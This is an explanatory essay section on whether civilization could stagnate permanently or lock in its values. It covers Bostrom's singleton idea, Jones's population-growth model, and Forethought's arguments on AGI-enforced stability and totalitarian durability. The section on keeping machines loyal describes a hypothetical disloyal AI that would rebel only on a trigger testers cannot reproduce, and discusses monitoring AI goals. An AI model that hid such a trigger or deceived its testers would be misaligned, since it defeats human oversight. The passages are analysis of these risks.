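A posthuman condition might be possible but too difficult to reach. Bostrom argues that if people can divide the work into feasible steps, difficulty only delays the result. This holds only if later steps do not become so much harder that progress almost stops.

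Difficulty would better explain permanent stagnation if some technologies could not be developed in steps. If any error made a system fail, and its builders could neither test its parts separately nor learn by trial and error, extra time might not help. Bostrom cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that safety mechanisms can make a system less safe by adding complexity. Hiring more guards, for example, raises the chance that one of them works for the attackers. But to cause permanent stagnation, complexity would have to block every route to a posthuman condition. If it prevented people from building advanced artificial intelligence, they might still learn to control ageing.

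*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology improves rapidly and then levels off, but new ones keep overall development growing exponentially. If Kurzweil is right, overall development would plateau only if new technologies stopped replacing those that had leveled off. Bostrom questions whether the overall pattern is exponential, and notes that the historian Vaclav Smil considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

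The remaining explanation is that humanity gives up further development, either deliberately or as a side effect of its institutions. Enough people would first have to turn against a process that now looks unstoppable. They would then have to prevent every country and underground movement from continuing research, and the policy would have to last for tens of thousands of years or longer. Bostrom adds that the means of achieving this must not themselves transform the human condition. If a government used mind-control technology to change what everyone wanted, or intensive surveillance to steer human development, the resulting society might already be posthuman.

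This last objection depends partly on definitions. A society that froze its technology by controlling people's minds might qualify as posthuman and so fall outside Bostrom's category of plateaus, but that doesn't show it would ever develop further. His doubts about whether a renunciation could be global and permanent apply however we classify such a society.

### Running out of people

Stagnation could also happen without a barrier or a decision. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what would happen to growth if the world's population shrank. Women in many countries already have too few children to replace the population. The average was 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, according to United Nations figures from 2019.

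In Jones's model, growth comes from ideas, and ideas come from people:

growth rate of A = αN^λ / A^β

Here A is the stock of knowledge, N is the number of people and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional people contribute to discovery, given that some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. In the simplest version, income per person equals A.

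If the population shrinks at a steady rate, the growth of knowledge falls towards zero so quickly that the stock of knowledge, A, never passes a certain ceiling. Suppose income per person is growing by 1 percent a year and the population is shrinking by 1 percent a year. Using estimates of λ and β from case studies of research, Jones finds that income per person eventually levels off at 1.6 to 1.9 times its current level. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would level off at about 2.7 times.

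Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because the population keeps shrinking after income levels off. The income plateau would therefore be a stage in a slow extinction. After 300 years, income would have made more than nine-tenths of its total gain, and the population would have fallen from eight billion to about 400 million.

Living standards might even fall during that stage, because people can lose knowledge, which the model assumes never happens. Jones mentions that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years and the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would become poorer.

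If the population grows at a steady rate instead, knowledge and income grow without limit. Jones calls this the Expanding Cosmos. In his main example, the population grows by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent. At that rate of population growth, there would be more people than atoms in the Sun within 10,000 years, so neither rate could last long on the timescales considered here.

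If the population stayed constant, people would continue to find ideas and income would rise without limit, but ever more slowly. With λ = 1, β = 3 and initial growth of 1 percent a year, income per person would be only about 31 times its current level after a million years, whereas it rose almost tenfold in the twentieth century. This civilization would never strictly reach a plateau, but its inhabitants would hardly notice the difference. Bostrom's reply that difficulty only causes delay is weaker over a finite horizon, because the delay might outlast it.

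Jones also asks whether a society could escape the Empty Planet. In the model, parents do not consider that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their descendants as a whole. A government could correct this by subsidising families. But as knowledge grows and the population shrinks, each additional child adds proportionally less to what people already know, and the case for a larger population weakens.

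In his main example, the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. Once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy eventually leads to an Empty Planet. A society that started with productivity growth of 2 percent a year would reach that point after about 260 years, by which time its population would have fallen by almost three-quarters.

This is a trap only in a limited sense, because people could still have more children. Doing so would no longer maximise Jones's measure of welfare, which combines income with the number of descendants, but a later generation might value descendants more. Jones allows that high-fertility groups might reverse the decline, and mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. He adds that automation and artificial intelligence might continue to produce new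 ideas even if the population fell, and says that his results are not a forecast.

### Growth limits in astrobiology

Some astrobiologists think civilizations might have to limit their growth to survive. They begin with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy seems old enough for a civilization to have spread through it, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, cite estimates that spreading through the galaxy would take 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old.

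Their proposed solution is that no civilization can sustain exponential growth. Those that attempt it collapse or slow down, and slow-growing ones may not have reached us yet. The evidence comes from human societies. On Easter Island, people may have caused a major population decline by depleting their resources. The !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert are intelligent but have not expanded exponentially. Other communities have long managed shared resources successfully.

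*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) concludes that if this solution is correct, lasting civilizations will tend to have shrinking, post-growth or steady-state economies. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves argue only for slower growth, and think a slow-growing civilization could still settle other planets. Growth that continues for a million years, however, has to be almost zero. A civilization that grew a thousandfold in that time would average only 0.0007 percent a year.

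In the sustainability solution, the growth that must slow is in population, territory and resource use. A civilization could stop expanding in all these ways and still improve its medicine, computers and understanding of physics. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect a permanent limit on a civilization's size, but much less reason to expect one on its technology.

The apparent emptiness of the galaxy adds little support, because it has many other possible explanations, including that life is rare. Slow growth could explain it only if the growth were extremely slow. A civilization that set out five billion years ago and spread 50 times more slowly than the slowest estimate above would have crossed the galaxy by now. Haqq-Misra and Baum claim only that the absence of visible aliens makes it more likely, not certain, that humanity must give up exponential growth.

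*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) proposes a more specific mechanism, based on research on cities by the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues. A city's economic output, patents, wages, crime and disease all increase roughly in proportion to N^β, where N is its population and β is about 1.2. A city with twice the population therefore has about 2.3 times as much of each, or 15 percent more per person. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this increase per person to people in larger cities interacting with more people. The length of a city's roads and electrical cables grows more slowly than its population.

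They also derived an equation for growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

A city of N people has total resources of Y₀N^β. Upkeep uses R per person, and each additional person costs E. If β is greater than 1 and the city has more than it needs for upkeep, its growth accelerates until N becomes infinite in a finite time. A real city would run out of resources first, unless a major innovation changed the model's parameters and postponed the crisis. The time between crises is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so with β at 1.2, a city with ten times the population has 37 percent less time to find its next innovation.

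Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city that would follow the same law. If β stayed between 1 and 2, a civilization could in theory meet every deadline for innovation forever, but missing one would probably set it back. If β rose above 2, perhaps because machines interacted mostly with one another, the crises would come so close together that they would all fall within a finite period. Wong and Bartlett call the eventual failure "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilization recognises where it is heading and puts stability and well-being ahead of growth.

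The measurements support the scaling law for cities better than they support the forecast for civilization. A comparison of large and small cities does not show how one city changes as it grows, and Wong and Bartlett describe the law's extension to the whole world as a conjecture. In the equation, population grows faster as output per person rises, but fertility has fallen as countries have become richer. Burnout and awakening are also not the only possibilities, since growth in Jones's model ends without anyone recognising a danger or deciding to stop.

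### Whether a plateau could last

A civilization that stops developing keeps the dangers it already has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise earlier studies for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, further development might reduce the danger by producing protective technology sooner. It would also make people richer, and richer people may be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

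The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* gives another reason, which is that faster development leaves less time at each level of technology. Suppose a civilization has to pass through ten dangerous levels before it is safe, and the risk of catastrophe at each is 0.1 percent a year. If it spends 50 years at each level, the total chance of catastrophe is about 39 percent. If it develops twice as fast, the chance is about 22 percent. If it stops at any of these levels forever, catastrophe is certain.

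Faster development brings transition risks, the one-off dangers of new inventions, sooner but does not reduce them. Stopping development would avoid future transition risks, but state risks, the ongoing dangers of existing technology, would remain. The most durable plateau would therefore have few dangerous technologies, or begin only after people had learned to control them.

Greater wealth may not make a civilization safer either. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the model, a commenter objected that even rich countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. If so, growth alone would not reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive. Even in that case, stagnation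 would not be permanent, because a stagnant civilization with dangerous weapons would also eventually be destroyed.

A plateau that people are able to leave also ends if one group resumes development. If 200 independent societies each had a one in a million chance per year of doing so, the plateau would last about 5,000 years on average. For it to be absorbing over a million years by the 1 percent standard, each society's chance would have to be below about 1 in 20 billion per year.

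The societies' decisions would probably not be independent. A shared religion might restrain them all, although they could also all abandon it at once. Rivalry would make restraint harder to maintain, because if one society resumed research, its neighbours would have a reason to do the same. A single authority that policed the whole world could suppress such a society, but the plateau might then last only as long as the authority did.

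## A single world authority and whether it could last

An authority that could stop research everywhere in the world would be a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton's decision-making agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

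### World states, moral codes and machines

A singleton could be a government, such as a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, but Bostrom also includes a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten, and a human mind copied onto a computer and then enhanced until it dominated the world. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same values, he would count them together as a single agency.

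Even a moral code could be a singleton. Suppose a code tells its followers to favour one another in business. Joining brings little benefit while few people follow it, but once most people do, outsiders lose so many customers that it is in their interest to join, and the code spreads to everyone. If the code were detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society, Bostrom would call it a singleton even though it had no ruler.

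All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, for example, every country might be better off if all disarmed, but no country will risk disarming alone. A singleton could disarm them all and still leave its inhabitants free to pursue very different aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom adds that a machine that enforced only a few background rules might be almost undetectable in daily life.

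A singleton could end even though, by definition, it can prevent every threat to itself. It could lose this ability over time or choose to dissolve itself. Bostrom claims only that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to stop internal challengers from emerging.

### Whether a singleton will form

The singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom considers it more likely true than not. His evidence is that political organisation has grown in scale, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with a single organisation for the whole world.

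The trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Peoples have often united against a common enemy, and a world state would have no outsiders to unite against. But Forethought points out that a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so the lack of one is weak evidence that none will form.

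States might create a singleton by treaty, perhaps after a disaster. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that another war could increase support for going further. Neither organisation gained the power to tax people or reliably stop its members from fighting, so both fell far short of his definition.

States are reluctant to give up such powers partly because they cannot be sure that others will keep their promises. Forethought suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, might solve this problem. Rival states could jointly build AI systems designed to pursue a compromise between their aims, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that the states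 would have to verify that all of each other's military and police machines were loyal to the treaty.

One country could instead conquer the others. In a world with several strong powers this would be extremely dangerous, but a large enough technological or industrial lead could make resistance hopeless. A head start gives a larger lead when economies grow faster. If two countries' economies double every 20 years and one is six months ahead, the leader's economy is only about 2 percent larger. If they doubled every month, the same six months would make the leader's economy 64 times as large. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make growth faster and faster, so that even a small lead could soon become decisive.

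The example assumes that the follower cannot steal or copy the leader's methods and does not attack while it still can. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single AI project would suddenly get so far ahead. Bostrom notes that better encryption might also make centralised control harder.

The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because even a singleton that lasted one year would make it true. But humanity might first go extinct, or spread so widely that no authority could unite it. If the chance per century were 2 percent for a singleton and 1 percent for each alternative, a singleton would have only a 50 percent chance of coming first.

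### Why a singleton might outlast past governments

*AGI and Lock-in*, a Forethought study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that a singleton could last. It begins with why past governments fell. Foreign powers conquered some, such as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Rulers died, and their successors had other aims. New technology favoured new values, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Soldiers and subjects rebelled.

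A single world authority would have no foreign rivals on Earth. AGI might also prevent internal collapse, because machines do not age and would have no reason to mutiny if they shared the authority's goals. To last, the authority would still need to preserve an accurate record of those goals, keep its machines pursuing them, and survive disasters and enemies.

### Storing goals without errors

Written records contain too little to settle new questions. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought of a technology invented long after their deaths. Forethought suggests storing whole minds instead, such as computer copies of the founders' brains or AI systems that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme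 Court.

A stored mind would be a long string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and bits occasionally flip by accident. A computer can correct these errors by keeping several copies of each bit, comparing them regularly and resetting any that disagree with the majority. Finnveden estimated how well this would work for a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, over a billion years. He assumed that the computer compares the copies once a day and that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day, a figure based on an error rate for computer memory.

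With three copies, the stored value changes only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²², per day. With five copies, three must flip on the same day. There are ten possible sets of three, so the chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³². The two extra copies make an error about 20 billion times less likely.

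| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit changes within a billion years | Bits changed in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Almost all |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | About 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 80 billion billion | Probably none (a 1 in 10,000 chance of any) |

A fire or an earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so Finnveden also considered keeping the data at five sites. If each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its data each day, and the others replace it within a day, the chance of losing all five at once within a billion years is about 0.04 percent. Five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times the original storage, which is practical for a few important minds.

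These results assume that errors are independent. A design fault, a hostile programmer or a worldwide disaster could damage every copy at once. If such an event happened once in ten million years on average, the chance of losing the data within a million years would be about 10 percent, whether there were five sites or five thousand. Forethought accepts this limit and claims only that, with redundancy, the remaining dangers are worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action. Somebody must also keep replacing worn-out hardware, so the record would probably not outlast the institution that looked after it.

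### Keeping machines loyal

An accurate record would be useless if the machines in charge stopped acting on it. Engineers do not yet know how to give advanced AI exactly the goals they intend. Forethought argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it could ban rival AI and so wouldn't need its own to be fast or cheap. It could also make do with machines of roughly human ability whose values were only close to its own.

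Loyal machines might still change as they learned. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, and they seem to be a loose mix of habits and intuitions that experience can alter. If machines were similar, an institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested version. For a new kind of question, it could start several unaltered copies, brief each one differently, and have them debate the answer. A machine that had to study one subject for years could work under supervisors that spent much less time on that subject and had to approve every new design.

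The institution could also have several machines vote on each decision. If each of five machines has a 1 percent chance of having drifted, and they drift independently, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 1 in 100,000. But copies of the same mind tend to have the same weaknesses. Suppose that one important decision in 10,000 involves a misleading argument that would fool every copy. Adding more copies could not reduce the error rate below 1 in 10,000, and an institution that made one important decision a year would err about 100 times in a million years.

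Forethought recommends voting only as a defence against random drift. To find weaknesses that all the copies share, testers would place copies in simulated emergencies, inspect their internal workings, and look for cases where well-informed copies strongly disagreed with less-informed ones. Some weaknesses would still be hard to find. For example, a disloyal machine might plan to rebel only when it saw the factors of a certain enormous number. The machine could easily check the factors, but the testers could not compute them, so they could not trigger the rebellion in a test. The institution would then have to detect the plan in the machine's internal computations, or supervise the machine whenever something unprecedented appeared.

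As a last resort, the institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its machines' values, including much of philosophy. Enforcing the ban would be risky, because a dangerous argument might persuade any guard that followed it far enough to recognise it. Forethought suggests that supervisors could watch for changes in a machine's goals without seeing the argument that caused them. This again requires a reliable way to tell what a machine's goals are. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AI could eventually develop it.

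### Questions the founders never considered

Even a perfectly loyal machine may not know what its goals require in a new situation. Suppose a world authority must guarantee each person one vote, and people then learn to copy their minds. If someone makes a million copies before an election, the rule could give them a million votes or one. The authority could ask the founders' stored minds, but they might answer differently depending on what they had learned first. Then there would be no original answer to preserve, and whatever the authority chose would become part of its values.

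New technology could also bring an institution's goals into conflict. Forethought gives the example of an authority that wants to stay in power, to obey a certain population, and to avoid interfering much with that population's beliefs. If a new technology led the population to want a different government, the authority would have to sacrifice one of these aims.

An authority could avoid most such dilemmas by halting technological and social change, which might help it last for millions of years. But if it did so too early, it would be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and so could not last for many billions. To survive that long, it would have to keep learning for a while and accept some risk of drift.

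If an authority let its machines study ethics, they might change its values for good reasons. Forethought grants that if there are moral facts that careful thinkers would discover, institutions with very different starting points might end up behaving in much the same way. One of them could still rule forever, but its founders would have had little influence over how it ruled.

As with dictatorships, whether values have lasted depends on how one describes them. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, in "modified but recognisable form". But the original US Constitution protected slavery and left most people without a vote, so one could also describe the same history as the gradual replacement of the founders' values.

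### Disasters, rebels and distance

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, according to Forethought. That is about one in a million per year, so an institution would have to reduce the risk 100-fold to meet the 1 percent standard over a million years.

Forethought argues that machines would be much harder to destroy than people. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines that ran on nuclear power or stored energy would not need crops, and germs could not infect them. An institution that kept spare machines and supplies all over the world could also recover from any local disaster.

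Rebels might be more dangerous because they could attack every site deliberately. Forethought thinks that a dominant institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could defeat it and from escaping into space to found a rival. If necessary, it could assign a machine to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. Eight billion watchers would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would drop below $20 trillion within two decades. Forethought is less certain about computer security, because a single attack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system.

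The institution could also split into factions. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling his government, police and army with digital copies of himself. But Forethought observes that copies of a human mind might conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Stalin wanted power for himself, so each copy might want to be in charge. Machines that pursued the institution's goals rather than their own power would have less to fight over, although they could still disagree about what those goals required.

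Distance would make drift and rebellion harder to correct. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so settlements on opposite sides could not vote on urgent decisions or reset each other's machines in time. Forethought replies that each expedition could carry its own error-corrected copy of the original values and an agreed procedure for settling differences if two groups later met. Such a network might count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which allows agents with the same goals to form a single agency.

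More settlements would also mean more chances of failure. If a million settlements each had a one-in-100-million chance each year of abandoning the original values, one of them would do so about every hundred years. Whether the others could bring it back under control would depend on how well a star system can defend itself.

A world authority could not prevent alien civilizations from arising, and they might be stronger than it when they first meet. Forethought cites models in which that meeting is probably billions of years away, so aliens are a serious objection to the idea that the authority could last for billions of years, but a minor one to the idea that it could last for a million.

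### How confident Forethought is

Forethought considers its arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but is less certain about loyalty. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot show that it has found every possible source of drift. It is especially confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth. Leaving aliens aside, it thinks a society probably could remain stable for a trillion years, and says its arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

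These judgements are about what would be possible if AGI existed, someone invested enough in stability, and a large majority of the world's economic and military powers created the institution and let it defend itself. Even then, the institution would end when usable resources ran out, and it might end sooner if its own values required it to stop.

Forethought's arguments do not give a hazard rate to compare with the million-year standard of about one in 100 million per year. Calculations show that data storage easily meets this standard if errors are independent, but nobody has made a comparable calculation for loyalty, which is the weaker part of the case.

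### Lock-in escape velocity

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that society has kept changing because people lacked the means to control the future and because events disrupted their plans. Technology might end both conditions. Rulers might stop ageing, choose the values of the next generation, or alter their own minds so that they could never change them again. A religious zealot, for example, might choose to become permanently certain that their religion was true. Once people had invented everything worth inventing, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power.

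In his book, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that history follows this pattern. The argument from loyal machines does not rely on this pattern, because it depends on a technology that past societies did not have. For the same reason, history cannot confirm the argument.

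A ruling group would not need all this technology at once. Forethought observed in an earlier study that the group could use each period of secure rule to prepare a longer one. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity, after the speed a rocket needs to never fall back. His example is a world government that secures its power for 10 years, then 20, then 40.

Longer periods can make a government permanent only if they also become safer. If each period were twice as long as the last, the government would be in its 17th period after a million years. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 17 percent chance of surviving all 17 and no chance of lasting forever. Here too, the hazard falls roughly as 1/t, which is too slow. If the chance of failure instead started at 10 percent and halved with every period, the government would have about an 81 percent chance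 of lasting forever.

Leaders might begin the process just to stay alive. Forethought suggests that AGI could speed up history so much that many wars and changes of power would happen within one lifetime. A government that had already built the surveillance and enforcement needed to survive such a period might then be able to make its rule last much longer with little extra effort.

MacAskill considers a single dominant power in the decades after AGI "reasonably likely", and expects at least that one country or alliance will become far stronger than the rest, but he gives no probability for a permanent singleton. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. He also estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the long-run future by about a third, mostly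 for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. That estimate covers every lasting influence he discusses, including some that could occur in a divided world, so it does not measure how likely a singleton is to last.

### Decay and competition

Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. People also change their values during their lifetimes. Software can be copied indefinitely, but its values often change too, and it consistently "rots". He also doubts that machines will keep their values in a separate module that the rest of their thinking does not change.

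These examples weaken the claim that immortality alone would preserve values more than they weaken Forethought's proposal. Firms and nations depend on people who have their own aims and eventually leave, and no firm can restore its founders to their original state of mind. Software often stops working because the systems around it change. An institution could largely avoid this problem by freezing its surroundings, but if it kept developing, it would have to keep adapting its machines, and each adaptation might introduce some drift.

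Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, agrees that technology could remove many sources of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited knowledge of what their people are doing. He thinks competition between societies is the source most likely to remain. This competition might end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the great powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements were easy to defend. If it continued, the most ambitious and hardest-working beings might come to dominate, which would be predictable even though nobody had chosen it. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in this reasoning.

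Like Forethought, he argues that the longer a society stays open, the more chances it has to enter a fixed state, and he adds that a few years under leaders who want permanent rule might be enough. The argument is weaker if an open society can ban permanent rule, but it would then indefinitely need an authority strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere. In his book, MacAskill accepts a version of this, proposing that people lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that MacAskill underestimates the danger, because a central power strong enough to limit competition could itself fix society's values.

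## Stable totalitarianism

A central power strong enough to stop all rivals could also try to control how everyone lives and thinks. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). In his account, totalitarian governments differ from others in trying to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. Few people want to change that much, so these governments rely on terror. They typically have an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under one leader, and control of the media, the armed forces and the economy. Authoritarian governments also rule without consent, but they mostly leave alone people who stay out of politics.

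*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls a totalitarian regime stable if it keeps power for centuries or millennia. This is a much weaker standard than being absorbing over a million years.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Caplan finds that Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and thinks Hitler would have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did, if his foreign policy had been less aggressive.

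The Soviet and Chinese regimes changed under new leaders. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish, which demoralised loyal party members. His successors silenced the critics, but as the party leadership aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find. In 1985 the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976, returned farming largely to private hands and moved towards a market economy.

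Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Senior officials had seen for themselves that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. Caplan rejects the idea that these systems collapsed because they did not work, since both regimes were secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

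A regime could protect its officials' faith by cutting off contact with other countries, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could conquer it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would avoid this problem. Its officials would have no freer country to admire and, like any singleton, it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Stagnation might even make it safer, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would have much the same protection, although each additional state might liberalise.

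North Korea's survival suggests that the dilemma is weaker than Caplan thought. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, while South Korea became far richer. Nuclear weapons now help protect North Korea from conquest despite its poverty. An isolated regime might therefore last a long time without ruling the world, although we can't infer much about millennia from 78 years.

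### How autocracies end

There have been too few totalitarian regimes for reliable statistics. Caplan counts the collapse of the entire Soviet bloc as basically one observation, because the events were closely connected. Political scientists have much more data on autocracies in general.

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues that dictators face threats from both the masses and the elites who help them rule. Elites have been the greater danger. Svolik's data cover 316 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or an established procedure such as an election. According to Davis's *Empirical Claims in Svolik*, insider coups removed more than two-thirds of them, while popular uprisings removed only 32, or about 10 percent. All other causes, including foreign invasion, account for less than a quarter.

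Coups caused as many as half of all dictators' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10 percent in more recent years, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. The share of exits due to revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, attribute the decline in coups partly to the changed aims of Western powers. If they are right, a dictator's risk of being overthrown depends partly on foreign governments, which a world state would not face.

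A dictatorship often survives the fall of its dictator. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. About 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. A country can therefore stay under autocratic rule for generations even if no single ruler or regime lasts long.

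The data of Geddes and colleagues contain 4,587 yearly observations, or about 16 per regime. Since each regime can fall only once, the average chance of falling was at most about 6 percent a year. Meeting the million-year standard would require a chance of at most about one in a hundred million a year.

These durations depend on what counts as the same regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran as having a single regime from 1925 until the Shah fled in 1979. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, divide the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy.

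Djuve and colleagues compiled a longer record, starting in 1789, in which regimes most often end through coups or transformations guided by the rulers themselves. Regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features break down more often than full democracies or full autocracies. This fits the Soviet case, where the regime became vulnerable after it began to loosen its control. Rulers who want to stay in power therefore have a reason not to start reforming.

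### Whether technology could prevent each ending

A world state could not lose a foreign war unless it first broke apart. It would also have no foreign neighbours to compare itself with, but its officials could still read about freer societies in the past or notice that one province was better run than another. To prevent such comparisons, the regime would have to falsify the historical record and keep any province from doing conspicuously well.

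Automated surveillance would make revolts harder to organise. Caplan doubts that this would add much to a totalitarian regime's lifespan, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Automated soldiers might make more difference. According to a survey in Saylor Academy's teaching materials, which covers forty confrontations between dictators and mass protesters from 1946 to 2014, the military ultimately decides whether a regime survives nonviolent protest. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated ones would do so only if their designers had built in that ability.

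Coups would be harder to eliminate. A ruler with automated soldiers and officials would need fewer human allies and so would have fewer potential plotters to fear, but each remaining insider might be more dangerous. An engineer who could alter the software of every automated soldier might be able to overthrow the government without persuading anyone, whereas a general has to win over other officers and hope that their troops obey.

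Succession has been the most serious problem for totalitarian regimes, and Caplan thinks technology might solve it. Brain scans could expose party members who secretly doubted the ideology, and genetic screening could exclude people who tend to think independently. He believes Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

Life extension would make successions rarer but would not remove the risk that a new ruler would end the regime. If each ruler held power for 25 years, a million years would contain 40,000 successions. To meet the 1 percent standard, the risk at each succession would have to be below 1 in 4 million. Thousand-year reigns would reduce the number of successions to 1,000, but the risk at each would still have to be below 1 in 100,000.

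A ruler who lived forever could also change their mind. Forethought allows that a world dictator might later give up power or reconsider their values. But it expects the people most likely to seize such power to be unusually sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and a dictator would never have to listen to opposing arguments. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead leave an AI system in charge. This would remove the need for human successors, but the regime would stay the same only if the AI's goals did.

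Technology can also help a regime's opponents. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc learn about the outside world and organise resistance. Caplan accepts that the effects of future technology are hard to predict, but expects it to eventually provide what stable totalitarianism would need.

### Seizing power with artificial intelligence

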